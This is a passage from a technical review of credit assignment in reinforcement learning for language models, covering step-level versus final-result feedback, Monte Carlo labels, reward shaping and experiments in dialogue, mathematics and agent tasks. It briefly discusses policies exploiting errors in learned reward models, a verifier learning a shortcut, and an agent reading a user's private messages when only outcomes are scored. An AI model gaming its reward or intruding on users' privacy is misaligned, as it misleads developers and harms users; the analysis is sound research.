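| Whether every step succeeded | 30 |

In Ren and Xie's chain, a strict end label takes exponentially many trajectories to learn from. Here, it is the most informative of the three labels, even though the judge gives it only once. It works badly when success is very rare and well when success is common, whereas a label with a lenient standard for approval works badly when success is common. A developer who can collect only end labels can therefore gain a lot by making the standard stricter as the model improves.

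## Can step feedback be computed from final results?

A developer who can collect only labels for final results can still train on step scores by calculating them from those labels. Jia and colleagues do this with least squares, fitting step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. Most methods for language models instead estimate how likely a good result is after each step. These estimates can help assign credit to individual steps, but converting them into rewards incorrectly changes which policy is best.

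### Counting successful continuations

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and a model can resume a solution from any point. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used both facts to label steps without human annotators. A model called the completer continues a partial solution $N$ times, and the developer counts how many continuations reach the right answer. The soft label for the partial solution's last step is the fraction that do. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation because it relies on repeated random sampling. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and trained a process reward model to predict the hard labels.

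Hard labels become more lenient as $N$ grows. If the completer can recover from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgement of 160 steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, but became less accurate as $N$ increased further. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements as $N$ grew. Reward models trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

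The labels take a lot of computation to produce. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra samples. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) estimated that collecting such data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. The labels are also noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, a soft label from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, which can easily hide the effect of a step that raises the rate by 0.1. *SCAN* (2025) addresses both problems.

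### Advantages and Q-values

A soft label estimates a Q-value, the chance of success after a step if the completer takes over. The corresponding advantage is how much the step changes that chance. Jia and colleagues proved that, for any policy $\mu$, the policy that maximises the sum of $\mu$'s advantages over an episode also achieves the best final result, but maximising the sum of $\mu$'s Q-values may not.

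For example, suppose a reference policy chooses each available action with equal probability. Action $a$ leads to a result of 0.5. Action $b$ leads to a second choice between two results, 0.6 and 0. The reference policy averages 0.3 after $b$, so its value at the start is 0.4.

| Path | Result | Q-values | Sum | Advantages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0 | 0.1 |
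| $b$, then 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 + 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $b$, then 0 | 0 | 0.3 + 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 − 0.3 | −0.4 |

The summed Q-values favour $a$, the worse action, because they penalise $b$ for the reference policy's poor second choice, which a trained policy would never make. The advantages also penalise $b$ at the first step, but the advantage at the second step cancels the penalty. In the example that Jia and colleagues use for their proof, training on Q-values leads to a result of 2/3 when 1 is achievable.

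Advantages work because they telescope. In text, each action determines the next state, so an advantage is the difference between the values of two neighbouring states. If $V^\mu(s_{H+1})$ stands for the final result $R(\tau)$, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h)\big] = R(\tau) - V^\mu(s_1).$$

Every advantage sum in the table equals the result minus 0.4. When a user or a software tool writes part of the next state, the equation holds on average over what they might write.

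This is potential-based reward shaping, the earlier construction that rewards changes in an estimate $\Phi$ of how promising a state is. In the general form that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the developer adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$ to the existing reward at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Setting $\Phi$ to $V^\mu$ before the end and to zero at the end, with no discount ($\gamma = 1$), turns a reward for the final result into exactly the advantages above. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the shaping must use the same discount as the return, and $\Phi$ must be zero once the episode has ended, to keep the same best actions.

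Breaking the second condition can reverse a ranking. Suppose two endings are worth 0.6 and 0.5, but an estimator rates them 0.4 and 0.7. If the total still includes those ratings as well as the results, the endings score 1.0 and 1.2, and the worse one ranks higher. The first condition matters for *SHAPE* (2026), which applies shaping to stages of reasoning with a discount that depends on length. Unless the return uses the same discount, the intermediate terms don't cancel, and the shaping can change the goal as well as the speed of learning.

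Estimation errors can also invalidate the guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove that when a model only approximates the advantages, the trained policy's possible loss grows with the size of the errors, the horizon and how poorly the data cover the policies' actions. A developer can avoid part of this problem by estimating a single value function and taking differences, because an error in an intermediate state's value is then added once and subtracted once, so it cancels in the sum. Errors in separately predicted step scores may not cancel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that avoids summing for this reason. It credits every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that step's score.

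Training on a reference policy's advantages also requires looking ahead to later steps. Picking the action with the highest advantage at each step is enough when the advantages belong to the best possible policy, as in the work of Knox and colleagues. In the table, that shortcut would mean choosing $a$.

### Who should measure the progress?

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call the change in success probability progress, and they call the policy that measures it the prover. Their training update scores a step with

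$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If $\pi$ is its own prover, the second term adds nothing new, because training on final results already favours the steps with the highest advantages under $\pi$.

A very strong prover is also unhelpful because it can solve the problem after almost any step. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ after a given step, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The following table compares a step where $p = 0.1$ with one where $p = 0.3$.

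| Attempts, $K$ | After the weaker step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In a search experiment with a small Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts worked better than two or 32. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the better of the two provers tested for training a 9-billion-parameter model. Setlur and colleagues explain that a prover needs to separate good steps from bad ones without disagreeing too much with the policy about which are which.

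That second requirement is necessary because their update lacks the telescoping guarantee. It credits a step with its own progress, but not with the progress of later steps. In the earlier choice between $a$ and $b$, with the evenly choosing reference policy as prover, suppose the trained policy has learned to pick 0.6 after $b$. With $\alpha = 1$, action $a$ scores $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ and $b$ scores $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The update favours the worse action whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5.

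Adding the later progress would restore the guarantee but remove most of what the prover contributes. From any state, the prover's advantages would then add up to the final result minus a constant, so on average the update would point in the same direction as training on the result alone. The scores could still reduce noise, but Setlur and colleagues also want the policy to explore steps that have high advantages under the prover even when the policy's own attempts fail, which requires an update in a different direction.

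### Reading step scores off a probability ratio

Yuan and colleagues avoid sampling continuations. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$ as an outcome reward model, with the score of a complete answer $y$ given by

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The training data contain only a label for whether each answer is right. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step's score is the part of the sum from its tokens. Researchers call these scores implicit process rewards. DPO uses the same ratio, and Rafailov and colleagues had already connected it to Q-functions. Yuan and colleagues showed that the connection doesn't depend on the training loss, so developers can also use a loss that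 needs no pairs of answers.

The scores up to step $t$ add up to

$$q_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The equation holds because the probabilities $\pi_\phi$ gives to all possible continuations add up to 1. Its right-hand side is an exponential average of the final scores over the reference model's possible continuations, so $q_t$ is a kind of Q-value, and a step's own score, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, is a kind of advantage. Over a whole answer, the step scores add up to exactly $r(y)$. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly discusses implicit rewards together with reward shaping.

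The equation shows that the step scores are consistent with the learned score for the whole answer. It holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the step scores are accurate. If the learned score is a poor measure of whether the answer is right, the step scores will be poor too.

The size of $\beta$ also affects what the scores mean. Yuan and colleagues proved that $q_t$ lies between the average of the final scores, which corresponds to soft labels, and their maximum, which corresponds to hard labels. It approaches the average for large $\beta$ and the maximum for small $\beta$. They used $\beta = 0.05$. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a partial solution that the reference model completes correctly 10% of the time then has a $q_t$ of 0.88, compared with a soft label of 0.1. One that it completes correctly half the time has a $q_t$ of 0.97, compared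 with a soft label of 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a value between the two limits may be more accurate than either, since hard labels overrate steps and soft labels underrate them when the completer is weak. This is plausible, but an intermediate value isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Accuracy also depends on whose success the developer wants to predict, since a soft label is right on average for the completer itself.

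The reward model can become outdated as the policy improves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes PRIME, which therefore keeps updating the reward model from outcome labels during training.

### Turn scores for agents

An agent on a shopping website may write thousands of tokens over many turns, and a separate score for each token adds noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use the probability ratio for whole turns instead. Their method, iStar, repeats the following cycle:

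1. The current policy attempts each task eight times.
2. A program or an AI judge rates the finished trajectories, and the ratings determine which are preferred in pairs of trajectories.
3. The reward model $\pi_\phi$ trains on the pairs with a DPO loss, using the policy that produced them, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference model.
4. Each turn $a_t$, including the agent's reasoning and its action, gets the score $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$.
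5. The policy trains on a combination of turn scores and final results.

Finally, iStar standardises the final results within the group of eight trajectories, standardises the turn scores across all turns in the group, and adds the two. If half the trajectories succeed, each turn in a successful trajectory starts with +1 and each turn in a failed one with −1. With equal weights, a turn in a successful trajectory that scores one standard deviation below average gets a total of zero. In a single-run ablation, this method worked better than adding the turn scores to the final result before standardising.

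Liu and colleagues show that the DPO loss fits a Bradley–Terry model in which a trajectory's score is the sum of its turn scores. But in a conversation, the reward model may still credit the agent for a lucky reply from the user, as ordinary DPO does. The theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't cover iStar, because iStar adds each turn's own score without the scores of later turns.

Other recent methods compare what happened after similar states. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formulas for GiGPO, which looks for identical observations in different trajectories and compares the returns that followed. GiGPO needs no extra sampling, but Liu and colleagues object that exact repeats are rare in open-ended language. *TreeHCA* (2026) creates its own comparisons by branching from chosen turns. It doesn't choose the branches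 at random, so it reweights their results to correct for the selection.

The returns after a step also reflect everything the agent did later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore shrinks each step's estimated credit more when less of the variation in returns comes from the action itself. For example, the true success rates of the available actions might have a standard deviation of 0.1, with one yes-or-no result per action and a success rate near 50%. The action then accounts for a variance of 0.01 and later chance for about 0.25, so the best multiplier is about 0.04. With eight results per action, it rises to about 0.24. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) links the agent's own trajectories into a graph, then similarly mixes step credit with outcome credit according to confidence.

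*AgentOPSD* (2026) instead keeps a running estimate of success. It starts the estimate at the group's success rate, updates it after every turn, and uses the changes to reshape the trajectory's advantage. *VETTA* (2026) adds credit adjustments for individual tokens. These average zero over a response, so the turn's overall credit stays the same.

### Can a model learn to check steps from final verdicts?

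The methods so far give each step a number without examining its reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to examine it, using a method called TIPS. Given a problem and a proposed solution, the model writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and judges whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if the judgment of the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but the update applies to the whole response, so training reinforces careful checking if it leads to better final judgments.

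Fan and colleagues support this idea with an information bound. Let $D$ be whether the solution is really right, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the model's written reasoning, and $B$ what the model represents internally before it starts reasoning. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid B) \ge H(D \mid B) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, B).$$

The left side is the information in the reasoning about the true step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about the result before any reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the error rate, and $H(D \mid Y,B)$ is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the step labels are known. Suppose the first term is one bit, as for a fair coin toss, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, so the second term is 0.47 bits. If the steps nearly determine the result and the third term is 0.1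 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the step labels. If the third term is 0.5 bits, the bound falls to 0.03 bits.

The bound is too weak to show that the model can find mistakes. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, whereas identifying the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, takes up to 3.5 bits. Reasoning that revealed only whether the solution contained an error could satisfy the bound. The case for TIPS therefore depends on the experiments.

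Fan and colleagues trained models to judge solutions, using 3,200 examples with outcome labels, and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and a version trained to reason at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2. In a control where the model output labels without reasoning first, its score rose by only 0.7 points. In another, training the first model to solve mathematics problems instead of judging solutions left its score at 62.8, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better problem-solving alone.

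Two annotators also checked the first model's output on 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47, and in 38 of those (63% of the sample) it also explained the error accurately. That rate is high enough to help find likely mistakes but too low to treat the labels as ground truth.

The bound suggests when the effect should weaken, and Fan and colleagues add the model's own ability as a further condition:

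- **Shortcuts.** If the model can guess the result before reasoning, it doesn't need to check the steps.
- **Poor outcome training.** If the final verdicts don't become accurate, the reward doesn't favour good checking.
- **A loose link between steps and result.** An agent may fail because it never looked for some piece of evidence, even though each action it took was valid.
- **A weak starting model.** The model may be unable to express useful checks in its reasoning.

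The evidence for the last two is fairly direct. On agent tasks, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and for one model it fell by 3.2 points on a question-answering task. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at judging final answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it learned a shortcut. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter. A developer can monitor both signals without step labels.

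### What final results leave out

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes predicting whether a step will lead to the right answer, as Monte Carlo labels do, from judging whether the step itself is correct. Setlur and colleagues accept this difference, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover the answer. Labels that predict success are reasonable if only the answer matters, but they are a poor basis for marking a proof, where each line must be valid.

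TIPS comes closer to judging correctness because it prompts the model to check whether each step is valid. But this standard of validity comes from the prompt and the model's earlier training. The outcome reward strengthens it only where checking validity helps predict the result.

Step advantages telescope when summed, so two trajectories that start from the same prompt and end with the same result have the same total advantage, whatever happened in between. Suppose an agent can finish a task with or without reading a user's private messages, and the final judge sees only the finished work. Reading the messages gets a positive score if it makes success more likely and zero if it makes no difference. No amount of sampling will produce a penalty for the intrusion itself. To penalize it, the developer has to let the final judge see what the agent did and count it, or judge the step by a separate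 standard.

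## Which kind of feedback has worked better in experiments?

The two main dialogue experiments seem to contradict each other. Lang and colleagues trained a better chatbot by judging whole conversations than by judging single turns, while Wu and colleagues got better results by judging every turn. In mathematics, step labels have clearly improved the choice among finished solutions, but they have helped less consistently in training the model that writes them. On agent tasks, step scores have usually helped, even when developers calculated them from final results alone.

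Few experiments vary only how often the judge gives feedback. Most also change the training algorithm, the cost of the labels or the measure of success, and any of these can determine which method performs better.

### Teaching a student

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO, their algorithm for final-state feedback, on a task called Education Dialogue. One language model plays a teacher who must explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Another plays a student who likes to learn in a particular way, such as through hands-on activities, and who may become rude, anxious or disengaged if taught another way. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start. Finding it out early can improve the rest of the lesson, so a turn can have long-term effects.

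Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the preferences. It was instructed to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching and a student who feels free to ask questions and disagree. The models being trained were much smaller versions of Google's T5, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

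Lang and colleagues compared their methods with two turn-level baselines. In the first, the judge saw two possible replies by the teacher and predicted which would lead to a better interaction. In the second, the researchers continued the conversation after each reply, and the judge compared the two finished conversations. The judge therefore no longer had to predict the outcome, which had been Lang and colleagues' main objection to turn-level feedback. Both baselines still treated each turn as a separate problem during training.

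The table shows how often each method beat three of the others, as judged by the language model Flan-T5 XL. Each figure is an average over three training runs per method, with 1,600 conversations per comparison. MTPO-τ is the variant of MTPO that plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

| Method | Against the fine-tuned starting model | Against turn-level RLHF, predicted | Against turn-level RLHF, played out |
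|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level RLHF, predicted | 83.6% | – | 51.5% |
| Turn-level RLHF, played out | 80.3% | 48.5% | – |
| Whole-conversation RLHF | 78.8% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

The two turn-level baselines nearly tied, so playing out the conversations made almost no difference. A judge's inability to see how a conversation will continue therefore can't be the main reason turn-level training lost. Lang and colleagues offer two other explanations that fit this result better: estimates of where a reply leads go out of date as the policy changes, and comparing two replies to the same message doesn't show how the conversation compares with one that took a different path from the beginning.

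Lang and colleagues also trained each baseline with Nash-MD, the single-answer algorithm that MTPO extends. These versions did worse than the RLHF versions, and MTPO beat them about 70% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because Nash-MD moves toward the optimum of an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stays closer to its starting point.

The results for whole-conversation RLHF are less clear than those for MTPO. Whole-conversation RLHF beat the first turn-level baseline 60.1% of the time, but this figure had a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of runs. It also beat the starting model less often than that baseline did. If a single Bradley–Terry score for each model explained the judge's choices, its win rate against the baseline and the baseline's win rate against the starting model would imply that it beat the starting model about 88% of the time, not 78.8%. MTPO-τ's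 leads over the turn-level methods were larger and varied less.

Lang and colleagues then had Gemini Ultra judge 1,000 conversations per comparison. With the 770-million-parameter models, whole-conversation RLHF beat the turn-level baseline 55% of the time and MTPO-τ beat it 72% of the time. With the 3-billion-parameter models, they beat it 82% and about 94% of the time. Whole-conversation feedback had a larger advantage with the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

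All the methods trained for 50,000 steps, but their labels would take different amounts of effort to collect. Playing out two conversations for every judged turn requires generating far more text than asking for a prediction, and a human judge would spend longer reading two conversations than two replies. The algorithms also differ, because only the whole-conversation methods pass credit back from later turns to earlier ones. In both turn-level baselines, the judge was asked about the quality of the whole interaction. The experiment therefore mainly compares how well each combination of feedback and algorithm serves the same goal.

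### Selling a car

The second test used a task called Car Dealer, in which one model tries to sell a car to another for as much as possible. Flan-T5 can extract the sale price from the conversation, which provides a program-like measure of success. Lang and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter models on either the price itself or comparisons between conversations, generated from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

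| Training method | Source of feedback | Average price score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The price | 58.4 |
| MTPO | Comparisons by an exact judge | 57.1 |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to comparisons | 53.2 |
| MTPO | A preference model fitted to comparisons | 58.6 |

Each score averages five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 or ±0.3. Every method learned from complete sales, so the test doesn't measure the effect of step feedback. In this test, training on comparisons instead of prices lowered MTPO's sale price by only about 2%.

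In the last two rows, MTPO achieved a price about 10% higher, even though the comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model therefore had the right form. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better to conversations unlike those in its training data. But MTPO also did better with the fitted judge than with the exact one, and the quality of the feedback can't explain that difference.

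### Scoring every turn on MT-Bench-101

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on preferences supplied by a small comparison model. They tested it on *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,388 dialogues of about three turns each. The dialogues cover 13 tasks, such as recalling earlier details, handling a change of topic and asking for clarification. GPT-4o mini scored every turn from 1 to 10, and Wu and colleagues averaged the scores within each dialogue.

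The starting model scored 6.22. Four of the training methods cover every combination of two kinds of feedback and two kinds of loss. DPO and Step-DPO train only on which output won. MPO and SPPO, an earlier self-play method, fit the policy to win rates with a squared-error loss. The table gives each method's best score in three rounds of training.

| Loss | Whole conversations judged | Every turn judged |
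|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser only | DPO: 6.36 | Step-DPO: 6.55 |
| Win rates | SPPO: 6.58 | MPO: 6.74 |

The choice of loss mattered at least as much as the frequency of feedback. Judging every turn raised the score by 0.19 with the first loss and 0.16 with the second, while changing the loss raised it by about 0.2 with either kind of feedback. SPPO, which learned from whole conversations, scored slightly higher than Step-DPO, which learned from single turns.

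OMPO, which adds the optimistic step to MPO, scored highest, at 6.78. Wu and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary across repeated training runs, so OMPO's lead of 0.04 over MPO may be due to chance. The larger gaps are more convincing because they appear in both rows of the grid. DPO was also unstable, falling to 5.39 in the third round.

A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolated the effect of the feedback. They ran one round of MPO twice, with the judge comparing either the conversation up to the current turn or the final state. Judging up to the current turn gave a score of 6.63, and judging the final state gave 6.46. They attribute the lower score to noise from later answers when the questions are unrelated.

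The results for individual tasks partly support this explanation. Current-turn feedback had its largest lead, 7.85 to 7.33, on a task where the user gives instructions first and supplies the material later. Final-state feedback did better on four tasks: general reasoning, mathematical reasoning, self-correction and proactive interaction. Its largest lead was in general reasoning, 5.54 to 5.26. In the two reasoning tasks, the user and the assistant work on a problem over several turns, so the end of the conversation should contain useful information about earlier replies. However, final-state feedback's other leads were small, and current-turn feedback did better on the task that requires clarifying questions, 6.18 to 6.03.

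MPO gained little from including later turns when judging the current one. How far this result applies to ordinary conversations depends on how the benchmark handles the user.

### Why the dialogue results conflict

In Education Dialogue, the student reacts to the teacher. In MT-Bench-101, GPT-4 wrote both sides of every dialogue in advance, and human annotators selected the best ones. In Bai and colleagues' standard procedure, the tested model receives the prepared conversation up to the current turn and writes only the next reply, so its replies don't affect later questions or the history it receives.

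Wu and colleagues changed this procedure so that the model's own replies stay in the conversation. They don't describe a simulated user, so the user's messages presumably still come from the script. If so, the user sends the same second message whether the assistant asks a clarifying question or answers at once. In the earlier example, asking was worthwhile because it led the user to supply useful details. Asking can't change what a scripted user says, which removes the main reason to look ahead.

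Some long-term effects remain because the model has to continue from its own replies. *MT-Eval* (2024) compared models that saw correct earlier replies with models that saw their own. Those that saw correct replies did significantly better on tasks that involved recalling information or refining earlier work, partly because early errors didn't carry over. A good first answer can therefore help with a later one, even if the user never reacts to it.

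Combining a script with the model's own replies can also produce odd conversations. In MT-Bench-101's self-correction task, the user complains about a mistake in the prepared answer. If the tested model hasn't made that mistake, the complaint makes no sense. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 8.16 on this task in Bai and colleagues' tests, where the prepared answer was in the history, but its starting score in Wu and colleagues' tests was 4.12. The two studies used different judges and scoring rules, so the mismatched complaints may explain only part of the difference.

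The studies also measured success differently. Lang and colleagues had a judge choose the better complete conversation, which matches the feedback that MTPO receives. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores of single turns, which matches training on a sum of step judgements. Each method did better on the measure closest to its own feedback. Neither study tested its models on the other's measure, so OMPO might still produce a better teacher, or MTPO might raise the average score per turn.

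The scoring rule can change which method wins, even on the same transcripts. Bai and colleagues normally score a dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn, because one bad reply can ruin a connected conversation. Suppose one assistant scores 9, 9 and 3 on three turns and another scores 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.7, but the second has the higher minimum, 6 against 3. A developer who cares about the weakest turn therefore can't assume the method with the highest average is best.

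### Choosing among mathematical solutions

In an influential early comparison, Uesato and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone produced about the same rate of wrong answers as training on step labels, and it required less labelling. However, to get few faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, they needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best system reduced the rate of reasoning errors in these solutions from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%, and the overall rate of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%.

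A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, more human labels and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. They trained reward models to choose among the model's solutions and measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

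Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because these were the most informative. In smaller experiments, they estimated that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

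The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against the outcome reward model's 63.8% when each chose from 100 solutions per question.

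These two reward models had very different training data. The outcome model learned from a set roughly ten times as large, but made up of randomly chosen solutions, while the process model had solutions picked to expose its weaknesses. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. Their large process reward model took the place of the human labellers, and all the small reward models learned from the same solutions. These received one of three kinds of label:

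- a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large process reward model;
- one label for the whole solution, also from the large process reward model;
- one label for the whole solution, based only on whether the final answer was right.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, and the final-answer check worked worst. The whole-solution labels came from either this check or a large reward model, and which of them is the proper baseline is debatable. The check rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which may happen unusually often in MATH. Lightman and colleagues therefore prefer the large reward model's labels as the baseline, but invite readers to decide for themselves.

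Of the two baselines, the final-answer check considers only the answer, while the large model's verdict also considers whether the reasoning is sound. Step labels keep the verdict's standard and add the location of the first mistake. Results improved when the verdict replaced the final-answer check, and again when step labels replaced the verdict. Part of the usual gap between process and outcome reward models therefore comes from a stricter standard, not from more frequent feedback.

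The experiment matched the number of solutions but not the cost of labelling them. Lightman and colleagues argue that both kinds of labelling take a human similar effort when there is no answer key, because a careful reader has to find a mistake before marking a solution wrong. In MATH, however, a program can check the final answer at almost no cost, so a developer with a fixed budget could get far more outcome labels than human step labels. The outcome model had some of this advantage in the experiment with the large models, but it still performed worse.

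### Training the model that writes the solutions

A reward model that is good at choosing solutions may still work poorly for training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers and the right format. An early version, trained from the base model with only these rewards, raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

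DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and listed the attempt among its failures. It gave three reasons. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step. Second, automatic step labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels were hard to collect at scale. Third, the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models help rank finished answers, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. This account is useful because it comes from people who built a strong system, but DeepSeek published no controlled comparison showing how much worse the process reward models did.

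Setlur and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about step rewards after testing rewards for progress. Reinforcement learning with these rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as with outcome rewards, and accuracy rose by more than 6%. They avoided DeepSeek's labelling problem by estimating progress from sampled continuations, which takes more computation than simply checking the answer.

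Wu and colleagues tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on MATH. All the methods in the next table started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. MPO and OMPO used final-state feedback in these tests.

| Method | Source of feedback | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Original Step-DPO | GPT-4 finds the first mistake | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| Step-DPO without GPT-4 | A comparison model judges steps | 87.5% | 56.2% |
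| MPO | A comparison model judges solutions | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| OMPO | A comparison model judges solutions | 87.8% | 57.9% |

OMPO scored 1 percentage point higher than the original Step-DPO on GSM8K and half a point lower on MATH. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MATH has 5,000, so the standard error of a single score is about 0.9 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH. The gaps are too small to show which method is better. The result is still useful because OMPO came close to the original Step-DPO with feedback that is much easier to collect.

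Wu and colleagues also ran MPO on these problems with the two kinds of feedback they had compared in dialogue. Both versions scored 87.3% on GSM8K. On MATH, judging finished solutions gave 57.3% and judging intermediate steps gave 57.2%, a difference of seven problems. Both versions used the same algorithm, starting model and comparison model, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of feedback frequency. But the comparison model may be bad at judging unfinished solutions, so the null result could mean either that step feedback doesn't help or that this model's step feedback wasn't good enough.

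*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the mixture of two rewards in logical reasoning tasks, one for the final answer and one for how well the written reasoning matched a known correct derivation. Training with the final-answer reward alone made the model worse than its starting point at abductive reasoning, which means inferring a likely explanation from observations. Giving the reasoning reward a weight of 20% restored and stabilised performance. This happened with both training-data mixtures in the study.

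The benefit may be larger here than in ordinary mathematics for two reasons. These puzzles come with a correct derivation, so the step feedback has none of the labelling errors that caused problems for DeepSeek. The study's main scores also require the reasoning to pass a check, and the final-answer reward does not measure reasoning.

Combining step feedback with feedback on the final answer also keeps the final answer as a constraint. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small models, warns that step feedback without a constraint on the whole solution can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

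### Shopping, puzzles and negotiation

Tasks on websites or in other software usually have a clear final result, but an agent takes many actions to reach it. Liu and colleagues tested iStar, which learns from final results how to score each turn, on two such tasks. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that matches the user's instructions. In VisualSokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

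Both agents started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The baseline, RLOO, compares each trajectory's final result with the average for the others in its group. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with the reported spread.

| Method | Feedback in training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Final result | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | Final result and token scores | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not applicable |
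| GiGPO | Final result and comparisons of identical states | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | Final result and turn scores | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

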